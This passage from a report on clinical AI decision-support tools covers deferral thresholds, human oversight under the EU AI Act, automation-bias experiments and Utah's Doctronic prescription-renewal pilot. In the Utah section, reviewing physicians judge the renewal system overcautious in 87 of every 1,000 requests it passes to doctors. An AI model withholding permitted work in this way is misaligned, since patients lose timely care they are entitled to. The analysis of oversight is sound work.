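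CoDoC's inputs were scores for yes-or-no questions, so the method, like conformal prediction, would suit the invented tool's diagnoses better than its free-text treatment plans. The mammogram result also shares a weakness with much of this research. It comes from decisions clinicians had already made in the ordinary way, so it assumes they would have decided the same after being told that the AI had declined to answer.

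### Asking a question first

When the problem is a missing fact, asking for it is often quicker than deferring. If the tool asks the GP about jaw pain, for example, the GP can ask the patient in ten seconds. The tool should ask a question only if the answer could change what it does next, and it should not delay a red-flag message to ask one.

Language models are not yet good at choosing whether to give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested this choice in Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model saw 50 synthetic cases with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence revealed, for a total of 200 test situations. The prompt did not tell the models how much evidence was missing.

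The models disagreed on what to do in 137 of the 200 situations. Once all the evidence had been revealed, Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen still asked for more in half of them. If a supplier lets the model decide when to defer, switching foundation models could therefore change how many cases reach clinicians, even if accuracy stays the same. It's safer to set the triggers for deferral in separate software and to require the tool to answer or defer after one or two questions.

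Yang and Wu also checked whether Qwen's questions were useful. In 105 situations, they compared the fact Qwen selected with one picked at random from the same list.

| After one more fact | Fact chosen by Qwen | Random fact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen gave a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Share of its diagnoses that were correct | 64.8% | 66.7% |

Qwen seemed more likely to commit to a diagnosis after getting the fact it had asked for, but its diagnoses were no more reliable. Both increases could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, it could mislead a GP, because a tool that asks a sensible question and then gives a firm answer looks more trustworthy than one that answers straight away.

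Finally, the researchers compared the three-way choice with a version in which Qwen could only answer or abstain. With two options, it gave 105 correct and 32 wrong diagnoses and abstained 63 times. When it could also ask, 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses became correct ones or deferrals, but it no longer gave 43 of the 105 correct ones. The total number of wrong diagnoses fell only from 32 to 30, so at least 12 of the 30 were in cases it had not misdiagnosed before.

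The study's cases were synthetic, the researchers ran the last two comparisons only on Qwen, and nobody had established which cases a model ought to defer. The instructions also described the task as a benchmark and not patient care, which may have affected how cautious the models were. Despite these limits, the results are a good reason not to assume that an "ask" option makes a tool safer.

### Who receives the case, and how fast

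Most of the invented tool's deferrals go to the GP who is already with the patient, and who then decides without a suggestion. This is quick, but it only helps if the GP knows something the tool doesn't or can find it out. If the GP opened the tool because they were unsure about a drug, returning the question to them leaves the patient no better off.

The supplier and the practice should agree on a second route for doubts the GP can't resolve. A dosing question might go to the practice pharmacist by the end of the day, and a diagnostic one to a specialist's advice line within two days. Each route needs a named role, a time limit and a fallback for when nobody responds. Without a fallback, a question the tool declined to answer may go unanswered while the patient believes that somebody is dealing with it.

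The practice also has to check that the people who receive deferrals have time to handle them. If 40 deferrals a day go to a pharmacist who can handle 30 (invented figures), 50 patients will be waiting by Friday evening. Each added day of delay makes a deferral more harmful, which by the rule above raises the threshold at which the tool should defer. The threshold a supplier sets for a well-staffed practice may therefore be too low for a short-staffed one.

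### What the clinician sees

Two experiments have tested whether people decide as usual after being told that the AI has declined to answer. Bondi and colleagues showed 198 members of the public 80 photographs that their software had deferred. Participants were right 61.9% of the time when told only that the AI had deferred, and 58.4% with no message. The researchers think the message may have made people concentrate harder.

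The clinical experiment had a more worrying result. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, about three-quarters of them physicians and the rest physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each clinician read nine written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, rated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were, and chose treatments. A patient could have one or more of these conditions, or none.

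The clinicians did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, a model scored each condition. The researchers had picked out 28 of the model's 135 predictions, and only about 10% of those 28 were right. One group of clinicians saw all the predictions, including these 28. The other group saw the words "the model defers to you" in place of the 28, but still saw the model's scores for the patient's other conditions.

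| Result for the 28 predictions | No AI | Bad prediction shown | Deferral message shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diagnosed a condition that was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed a condition that was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Gave an unnecessary treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed a necessary treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Overall accuracy almost recovered when the message replaced the bad predictions, but clinicians made different kinds of errors. Those who saw the message missed 42% of the necessary treatments, compared with 31% without AI, a statistically significant difference. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but this increase was not significant, so the evidence that clinicians miss more after an AI abstains is weaker for diagnoses. The message was no better than a bad prediction at preventing missed treatments, and its whole benefit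 came from fewer unnecessary diagnoses and treatments.

The study always presented the cases without AI first, so tiredness may explain part of the change. The clinicians were also answering an online survey, where missing a treatment harms nobody. But the researchers chose the deferrals by hand, with the right diagnoses available, so a real tool would choose less well.

The invented tool's deferrals would prevent fewer errors if clinicians do miss more after a deferral. In the experiment, missed treatments rose by about 35% in relative terms. If the clinicians' error rate on deferred cases rose by the same proportion, from 10% to 13.5%, they would make 27 errors a week on those cases instead of 20. The total would be 43, and deferral would prevent 7 errors instead of 14. This assumption is pessimistic, because other kinds of error did not increase.

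Jabbour and colleagues tested only one wording, so their results can't show which would be best. They offer three possible explanations, and each has a different implication for the message:

1. Clinicians may read "defers" as a sign that the condition is absent. In that case, the message should state that the condition is still possible.
2. The conditions with scores may come to mind more easily than the one without. The message should then name the missing condition as prominently as the others, or the tool should withhold all its scores for that patient.
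3. The message may make the case seem harder and push clinicians into slower, more analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. A change of wording would probably do little about this.

The first explanation has some evidence against it. Before continuing, clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should decide for themselves. They missed more treatments anyway, so a line in the training material is unlikely to be enough. Familiarity with AI may help. Among clinicians who had used AI in their work, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%, compared with a rise from 30% to 43% among the others. But the researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was small and somewhat older.

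For the woman with the headache, "Giant cell arteritis not assessed, and still possible. Not recorded: jaw pain, eyesight" is a better candidate than "The tool defers to you." It names the disease, makes clear that it hasn't been ruled out and shows the GP what to check. Nobody has shown that this wording works, but the supplier could test it by randomly assigning GPs to different wordings. The test should count missed diagnoses separately from unnecessary ones, because an overall accuracy score would have hidden the problem that Jabbour and colleagues found. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 31% and 42%, it would need about 460 decisions per wording on patients who need treatment. That figure includes the 1.5 multiplier that the Kenyan trial used to account for patients who share a clinician.

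The supplier also has to decide whether to show the answer that the tool would have given. Both experiments seem to support hiding it, but the predictions were wrong half the time in Bondi and colleagues' wildlife experiment and about 90% of the time in the clinical one. The invented tool would have been right on 166 of its 200 deferred cases (83%). When the wildlife software was wrong about a photograph, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, below the 50% they would have got by guessing. Seeing a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points, and seeing a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. If GPs reacted in the same way (a big assumption), showing them the invented tool's answers would raise their accuracy slightly overall.

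The case for hiding the answer is therefore strong for red flags and for patients outside the tool's intended use, on whom its accuracy hasn't been tested. The case is weaker when the tool's confidence is only moderately low. A compromise, which neither experiment tested, is to let the GP open the hidden answer after recording their own diagnosis.

### Too many deferrals and too few

Tang and Chen point out that a tool's confidence can be too high or too low. Overconfidence lets errors through with too little scrutiny, and underconfidence sends clinicians cases that the tool could have handled.

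Too many deferrals take up clinicians' time, keep patients waiting, and may lead GPs to ignore the messages, as Penda's clinicians at first ignored many of AI Consult's alerts. A GP who has dismissed 30 unnecessary deferrals this week may dismiss the one about the woman with the headache. If the tool defers too rarely, GPs are left with wrong answers that nothing on the screen distinguishes from right ones.

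Telling the two problems apart requires logs that record the trigger, the confidence estimate, the answer the tool withheld, when somebody took over the case, and the final decision. The table lists patterns to look for. None of them is proof, so each row also gives another possible explanation.

| Pattern in the logs | Likely problem | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The withheld answer matches the clinician's decision in almost every deferred case | Too many deferrals | Both made the same mistake |
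| The time from deferral to decision keeps growing | Too many deferrals for the staff available | Somebody is on leave |
| GPs close the message within two seconds, or reword the note until they get an answer | Too many deferrals, or an unhelpful message | The GP had already decided |
| GPs reject many answers whose confidence was just above the threshold | Too few deferrals | GPs distrust the tool in general |
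| The tool answered notes that contain a red-flag term | Too few deferrals | The note says the patient does not have the symptom |
| Patients come back within days and get a different diagnosis | Too few deferrals | The illness was too early to recognise |

Too few deferrals are harder to detect than too many. GPs will complain about unnecessary deferrals, but they usually don't know when they have accepted a wrong answer. Somebody therefore has to read a random sample of the answered cases, and a small sample can easily miss the problem. If 2% of answers are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no errors.

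When the supplier finds a problem in the logs, it should identify which trigger is responsible before changing the confidence threshold for every case. If most of the unnecessary deferrals come from the rule about headaches after 50, for example, raising the threshold will only add more. It would be better to change that rule so that the tool asks about jaw pain and eyesight first, and defers only if the GP reports a symptom or can't answer.

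## Making human oversight work

The invented GP tool defers 200 of its 1,000 weekly cases and answers the other 800, 16 of them wrongly. Only the GP can keep those errors from reaching a patient. Human oversight means the arrangements by which a person can understand, check, override or stop the tool, and almost everyone who writes about clinical AI wants it. *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders* (Triantafyllidis, Segkouli and colleagues, 2025) examined five systematic reviews and reports a unanimous recommendation for continuous human oversight, but the recommendation doesn't show that overseers catch the errors.

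### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed legal text on the subject. It covers high-risk systems, which would include the invented tool, and is due to apply to medical devices from August 2028. The version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page has five paragraphs:

1. Suppliers must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
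2. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This includes risks from misuse that the supplier could reasonably foresee.
3. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The supplier can build the measures into the system, identify measures for the deploying organisation to carry out, or do both.
4. The people who oversee the system must be able to do the five things in the table below, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.
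5. Two people must confirm each match made by a system that identifies people remotely from biometric data. This paragraph doesn't concern clinical tools.

| Clause of paragraph 4 | What the overseer must be able to do | Example for the invented tool |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | The GP knows that the tool is only for adults |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output (automation bias) | Training includes fluent answers that are wrong |
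| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The screen explains what "likely" means |
| (d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | The GP can dismiss a suggestion with one click |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | The practice can switch the tool off, and consultations continue without it |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't limit how many wrong answers overseers may accept. If GPs accepted all 16 wrong answers, a regulator could argue that they weren't overseeing the tool "effectively", but the Act doesn't define the word. The Act also doesn't require a person to approve every output, because paragraph 3 lets the amount of oversight vary with the risk.

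The United States has no federal equivalent, because criterion 4 of the decision support exemption covers only what the supplier intends. State licensing laws are stricter about prescribing, which they allow only licensed professionals to do.

British data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing of health data. Since a 2025 amendment, a decision counts as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement. A GP clicking "accept" without reading the suggestion would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

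In 2021 the FDA, Britain's MHRA and Health Canada jointly published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is to focus on how well the human and the AI perform together, not just on the model. The principles aren't binding, but a supplier can measure this combined performance.

### Approval, later review and sampling

A doctor who approves every output can stop an error before it reaches the patient. A doctor who reviews every output afterwards can still correct a wrong prescription if the harm is slow and reversible. A doctor who reviews only a sample can estimate the error rate and spot patterns, but cannot correct errors outside it.

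HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes an acne app from Nolla Health that uses all three approaches in turn. The app began prescribing to patients in Utah on 5 October 2026. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 400, the app prescribes by itself, and a physician reviews those prescriptions each week. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

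Suppose the app wrote 500 prescriptions a month at that last stage, and five contained a serious mistake (invented figures). A reviewer who read 50 of the 500 would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the five. Those odds would not be acceptable for insulin, but they may be for the eight acne creams and gels in the pilot, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

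The hypothetical tool only makes suggestions, so the GPs using it approve or reject each one. Whether this protects patients depends on how well the GPs can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. Half of the physicians could see the original suggestions, while the other half could see a version in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six.

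The physicians given sound suggestions had an average diagnostic reasoning score of 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given the altered ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Using the suggestions was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the whole unadjusted difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower.

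Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias, but the physicians with altered suggestions also lost the benefit of three good ones. The trial can't fully separate these effects because no group worked without AI. In Jabbour and colleagues' 2025 experiment on deferral, clinicians got 66% of the diagnoses right without AI and 56% when they saw a bad prediction. So wrong advice probably misleads clinicians, though perhaps by less than 14 points.

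The problem could also be worse in practice. Half of the cases in the altered group contained an error, whereas the hypothetical tool is wrong in one answer out of 50. A GP who has just read 49 correct answers may not check the next one carefully.

Experience makes clinicians less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but not enough to make their oversight reliable. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

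A warning about the particular case may work better than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, researchers gave 72 physicians suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each suggestion, a rating and a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

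The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The researchers also wrote the errors, and other models may spot a planted error more easily than a mistake they would make too. A supplier could still copy this design cheaply.

Explanations have been more disappointing. In an earlier experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients With Acute Respiratory Failure* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 clinicians predictions from an AI model, some of them systematically biased. The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, from 73.0% without AI. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could have been due to chance. The highlights often pointed to irrelevant parts of the image, which should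 have made clinicians suspicious.

Those explanations were images, but written ones can also mislead. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested 308 members of the public. Explanations made them rely more on a model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Links to sources reduced their reliance on wrong answers.

### When checking adds as many errors as it removes

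A reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose the GPs catch half of the 16 wrong answers but wrongly override 1% of the 784 right ones (invented figures). They prevent 8 errors and add about 8, so the patients as a group gain nothing from the check.

Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. Checking reduces the number of errors only if:

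*se* > *f*(1 − *e*)

The table shows the break-even point for a reviewer who catches half of the errors.

| Wrong answers before the check | Wrong overrides at which the check stops helping |
|---|---|
| 17% | 10.2% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% |

As the tool improves, its reviewers have to become more careful to remain useful. A GP who wrongly overrides 1% of the tool's correct answers helps when the tool is wrong 5% of the time but does harm when it is wrong 0.5% of the time.

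Counting errors equally can make the GPs' check look worse than it is. A GP might catch a missed drug allergy but add a needless blood test. If the 8 errors that the GPs catch each week have a severity score of 100 each, and the 8 that they add have a score of 20 each, the check reduces the weekly total by 640. The supplier therefore needs to know the severity of both kinds of error.

Nobody knows the two rates for a tool like this one, but a practice can measure them with test cases. Airports test security screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. A practice could give its GPs invented patient records with some right and some wrong suggestions, and count how many of each they accept. It would have to keep these records separate from those of real patients, and GPs who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

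### Skills after a period with AI

GPs may also catch a smaller share of errors over time if they get out of practice at making diagnoses themselves. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which concerns software that recognises polyps on colonoscopy video, not language models.

Four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021 and used it for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

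The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may have missed more. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, especially for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may instead have become less attentive without the software's prompts, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

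A similar loss among GPs would weaken oversight of the hypothetical tool. If they caught 40% of its errors instead of 50%, they would prevent 6.4 errors a week while still adding about 8. A practice could have its GPs work without the tool on some days and track their accuracy on those days. It would lose some of the tool's benefits, but it would be better prepared for outages.

### Five ways to organise the check

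**The clinician commits first.** The tool can hide its suggestion until the GP has entered a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 members of the public. Designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance compared with showing an explanation. Participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so a supplier that goes by user satisfaction may drop the safer version.

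The evidence from clinicians is less clear. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning et al., 2025) randomly assigned 70 clinicians to different ways of working on written cases. They scored 82% if they gave their opinion before seeing the AI's, 85% if they saw the AI's first, and 75% if they had only conventional resources. The difference between the two AI groups could have been due to chance. The AI alone scored 90%, so its opinion was usually worth following, which made the trial a poor test of what happens when the AI is wrong.

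Penda's AI Consult critiques the clinician's plan, so the clinician still practises making decisions, and the tool can stay silent when it finds no problems. But the model reads the plan before it comments and may agree with a mistake, as the first version's advice often did. Everett and colleagues avoided this by having the AI and the clinician assess the case separately before the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed. A supplier could do the same by giving the model the GP's findings but not the diagnosis.

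The tool also needs a way to respond when the clinician disagrees. Chen and colleagues found that AI systems fixed far more errors after an explained correction than after a bare rejection. Even so, only 56.0% of runs with an explanation recovered in a clinically defensible way, compared with 15.0% after a bare rejection. An "override" button that only rejects the answer would therefore be a poor design for a tool that follows a patient over several visits. After a correction, the GP should reread the whole plan.

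**Sources appear beside claims.** This saves the GP from searching for the passage behind each statement, but it does little about omissions. The result from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues supports this design, although their participants answered general questions, not clinical ones.

**The practice protects time for review.** If checking an answer takes two minutes (an invented figure), checking 800 a week takes about 27 hours. The only direct evidence on time pressure comes from Rosbach and colleagues (2024), who had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images with and without it. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first estimate in 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. A practice that can't spare 27 hours could restrict the tool to fewer kinds of case.

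A physician can review a system's work after it interviews the patient but before the patient gets any advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google researchers tested this with a version of AMIE, an experimental system that interviews patients by text. Guardrails stop the system from giving the patient individual medical advice. It takes the history, then sends a summary, a proposed diagnosis and a plan to a primary care physician, who edits them and decides what to tell the patient. Under this arrangement, a physician still approves every output.

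Researchers compared guardrailed AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians working under the same restrictions, using 60 scenarios with patient actors. AMIE took better histories and proposed better plans, and the final decisions made after a supervising physician's review were also better. Supervision took less time than full consultations had taken in earlier research.

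The comparison probably understates how well clinicians perform, because they had to interview patients by text and weren't free to advise them, which isn't how they normally work. The supervisors also saw only what the system had asked about and written down. If the summary for the 72-year-old woman with a headache didn't mention jaw pain, the reviewing physician would have to notice the gap and send somebody back to ask.

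The evidence for these designs doesn't justify making any of them compulsory. For the invented tool, the most promising combination is to have the GP enter a diagnosis first and the tool show its own answer only if it differs or adds something. The GP would then have far fewer than 800 suggestions to read. But if the GP and the tool made the same mistake, nothing on the screen would warn the GP or the patient.

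### Whether a clinician must decide every case

The strongest reason to keep a clinician in charge of each decision is that the patient may say or show something that isn't in the record. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients sometimes mention a headache or a rash when they come to renew a prescription. A clinician must then work out whether the drug is the cause. Software can screen for headaches only if someone has thought to include the question.

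A model's error can also affect more patients than one doctor's bad habit, because it can recur with anyone who has a similar case. Feier and colleagues argue against autonomous use because a single missed urgent referral can outweigh many correct answers, and their tests found such failures even in models with excellent average performance. When a clinician decides, patients also have someone to question and hold responsible, although this is worth little unless the clinician has actually considered the case.

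People who favour supervised autonomy start from that last condition. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes a speaker's warning that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea". If a tired doctor approves 200 renewals at the end of the day, the doctor's signature may add delay without adding safety. It can also hide the risk, because everybody assumes somebody has checked.

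There is evidence that human judgement can make a good system worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Where the AI alone was better than the person, adding the person tended to lower performance. In medicine, GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who used it in a diagnostic trial (Goh et al., 2024), although someone else had already collected the facts of each case.

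Delay also harms patients. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a hospital group, said that up to 40% of today's providers may have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). A patient who can't get an appointment may get no treatment unless a machine makes the decision.

Autonomy is easiest to defend where the task is narrow, software can check the main dangers with fixed rules, and a doctor can reverse a mistake in time. The invented tool's task is too broad, because it names a diagnosis from whatever the GP writes, so GPs should keep deciding every case. Renewing a prescription for blood pressure tablets comes much closer to meeting all three conditions.

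### Prescription renewals in Utah

On 6 January 2026, Utah signed an agreement with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI system renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) describes how it works. Patients prove their identity and choose a drug that a doctor has already prescribed. The system checks the prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose. It covers about 190 drugs, excluding injectables and drugs for pain and ADHD.

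The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived the requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

Utah plans to reduce doctors' review of AI prescription renewals in stages. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, doctors review every renewal in the first phase and 10% in the second, and the third involves random sampling. Accounts differ on when the first phase ends. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says doctors review the first 250 patients before the renewal and the next 1,000 afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* says the figure of 250 applies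 to each class of drug.

By the rule of three, finding no serious errors in 250 patients rules out only error rates above 1.2%. If the 250 patients are spread across all the drugs, doctors might review only one or two renewals of some drugs before the system starts working alone.

In May the state published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The table shows the percentages as numbers per 1,000 requests.

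| System's decision | Requests | Reviewing physician agreed | Reviewing physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Pass to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 (found the system too cautious) |

When the first physician wanted more information before a renewal, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. In the remaining 3%, or about 22 in every 1,000 requests, neither did.

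The 97% figure is biased upward because only the disagreements got a second review. A second physician could turn a "no" into a "yes", but nobody rechecked the 655 renewals that the first physician had approved, some of which a second might have rejected. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic. They also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so they could easily miss a symptom it hadn't asked about. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, adds that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. This suggests that the system is consistent with ordinary practice, but the doctors and the system could miss the same problems.

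The safety record is encouraging but short. About three months after the launch, the state reported on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. When its doctors and its system disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. The state had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

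The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after it was made, and in April it called for the programme's immediate suspension. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports the board's argument that patients who keep renewing without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. This danger is real, but it also exists when a busy doctor renews a prescription without seeing the patient. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill, which answers the objection for the first phase but not for later ones.

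Academic critics differ in how strongly they object to Utah's AI prescribing pilot. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, thinks it deserves "thoughtful analysis" rather than outright dismissal. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, she warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania wants a licensing system for AI and calls Utah's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" in the subtitle of *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026).

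Mello's warning already applies. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors found it overcautious. The agreement rates from the first five months would then come from an earlier version of the system. The state says it isn't rushing to make the system less cautious.

Utah has since responded to some of the criticism by setting up a working group with the medical board, starting an independent evaluation and removing at least one drug from the list. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three further pilots, including another renewal service, August AI. HealthDay reports that August AI and Expect Fitness, which plans pelvic floor exercises, need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight. A physician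 chosen by the board oversees the reviews for Nolla's acne app.

In October, doctors still had to approve every Doctronic renewal, so the pilot had not yet tested the system acting on its own. Before letting doctors review only a sample of renewals, the state could have outside doctors judge some requests without seeing the system's recommendation, and add invented requests that nobody should approve. These checks would show how many bad renewals the system recommends and how many of those the reviewers catch. The state could then randomly assign renewals of low-risk drugs to a doctor's approval beforehand or review afterward, and compare the two groups' harmful renewals and days without medicine.

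## Adopting the tool and assigning responsibility

Suppose a group of GP practices is deciding whether to buy the hypothetical tool for its 1,000 consultations a week. The supplier may have tested the tool well, but probably not on notes written by this group's doctors. In England, DCB0160 requires the group to produce its own safety case, and the group has to get much of the information for it from the supplier.

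### Documents from the supplier

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with clear, comprehensive instructions, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 13* page. This requirement is due to apply to medical devices from August 2028.

The closest US requirement comes from a certification programme for health record software run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). The programme is voluntary, but doctors and hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in some Medicare payments. Since January 2025, developers of certified systems have had to disclose "source attributes", a set of facts about each decision-support tool they supply. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* counts 13 attributes for tools based on published evidence and 31 for predictive tools. ONC defines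 a predictive tool broadly enough to include a language model that recommends treatment, but its *Decision support* page lets the developer decide whether a product fits the definition.

| Subject | EU Article 13 | US source attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended purpose, and foreseeable uses that create risks | Purpose, and uses the developer warns against |
| Data | Input requirements and, where appropriate, facts about training and test data | Development details and input features |
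| Performance | Accuracy, what could reduce it and, where appropriate, results for particular groups | Performance measures, external validation and steps to ensure fairness |
| Results on local patients | Not listed | Validity and fairness in local data |
| Changes | Changes planned in advance, and software updates | How often the developer updates and revalidates the tool |
| Oversight and logs | Measures for human oversight, and how to collect logs | Not listed |

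Neither list specifically includes the name and version of another company's foundation model. The US list was also weaker than it looks, because developers could state that they had no information on external validation or local results.

The US requirement is about to end. ONC proposed removing the source attributes in December 2025 and adopted the proposal in a final rule on 28 October 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* gives 28 December 2026 as the date the rule takes effect. ONC also removed the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, but it kept many of the other certification requirements it had proposed to drop.

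ONC based its reasoning on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. This is plausible, since a GP with ten minutes per patient is unlikely to read 31 attributes, but the organisation choosing the tool has more time and more use for them. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Other hospital and clinician groups objected that removing it would shift the work of vetting AI onto healthcare providers, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has said that it may revisit AI oversight in a later rule.

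ONC's cuts to certification requirements probably won't lower prices for buyers. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) notes that ONC assumes developers will spend their savings on innovation rather than price cuts.

In any case, the old rule covered only tools that came with a certified record system, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) explains, so it didn't cover a separate product that doctors open in a browser. A buyer can still use the old list as a questionnaire. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) has the official text, including questions about how often the developer checks validity and fairness. The GP group should add questions about the foundation model's version, the hazard log, and the number and type of cases behind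 each test result. If a supplier refuses to answer, the group can't complete its safety case and has a good reason not to buy.

### Testing on the organisation's own patients

The best-known warning about relying on a supplier's figures involves an older kind of software. In a 2021 paper, Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis alert from Epic, a maker of health record systems, on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The alert's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents, and it missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

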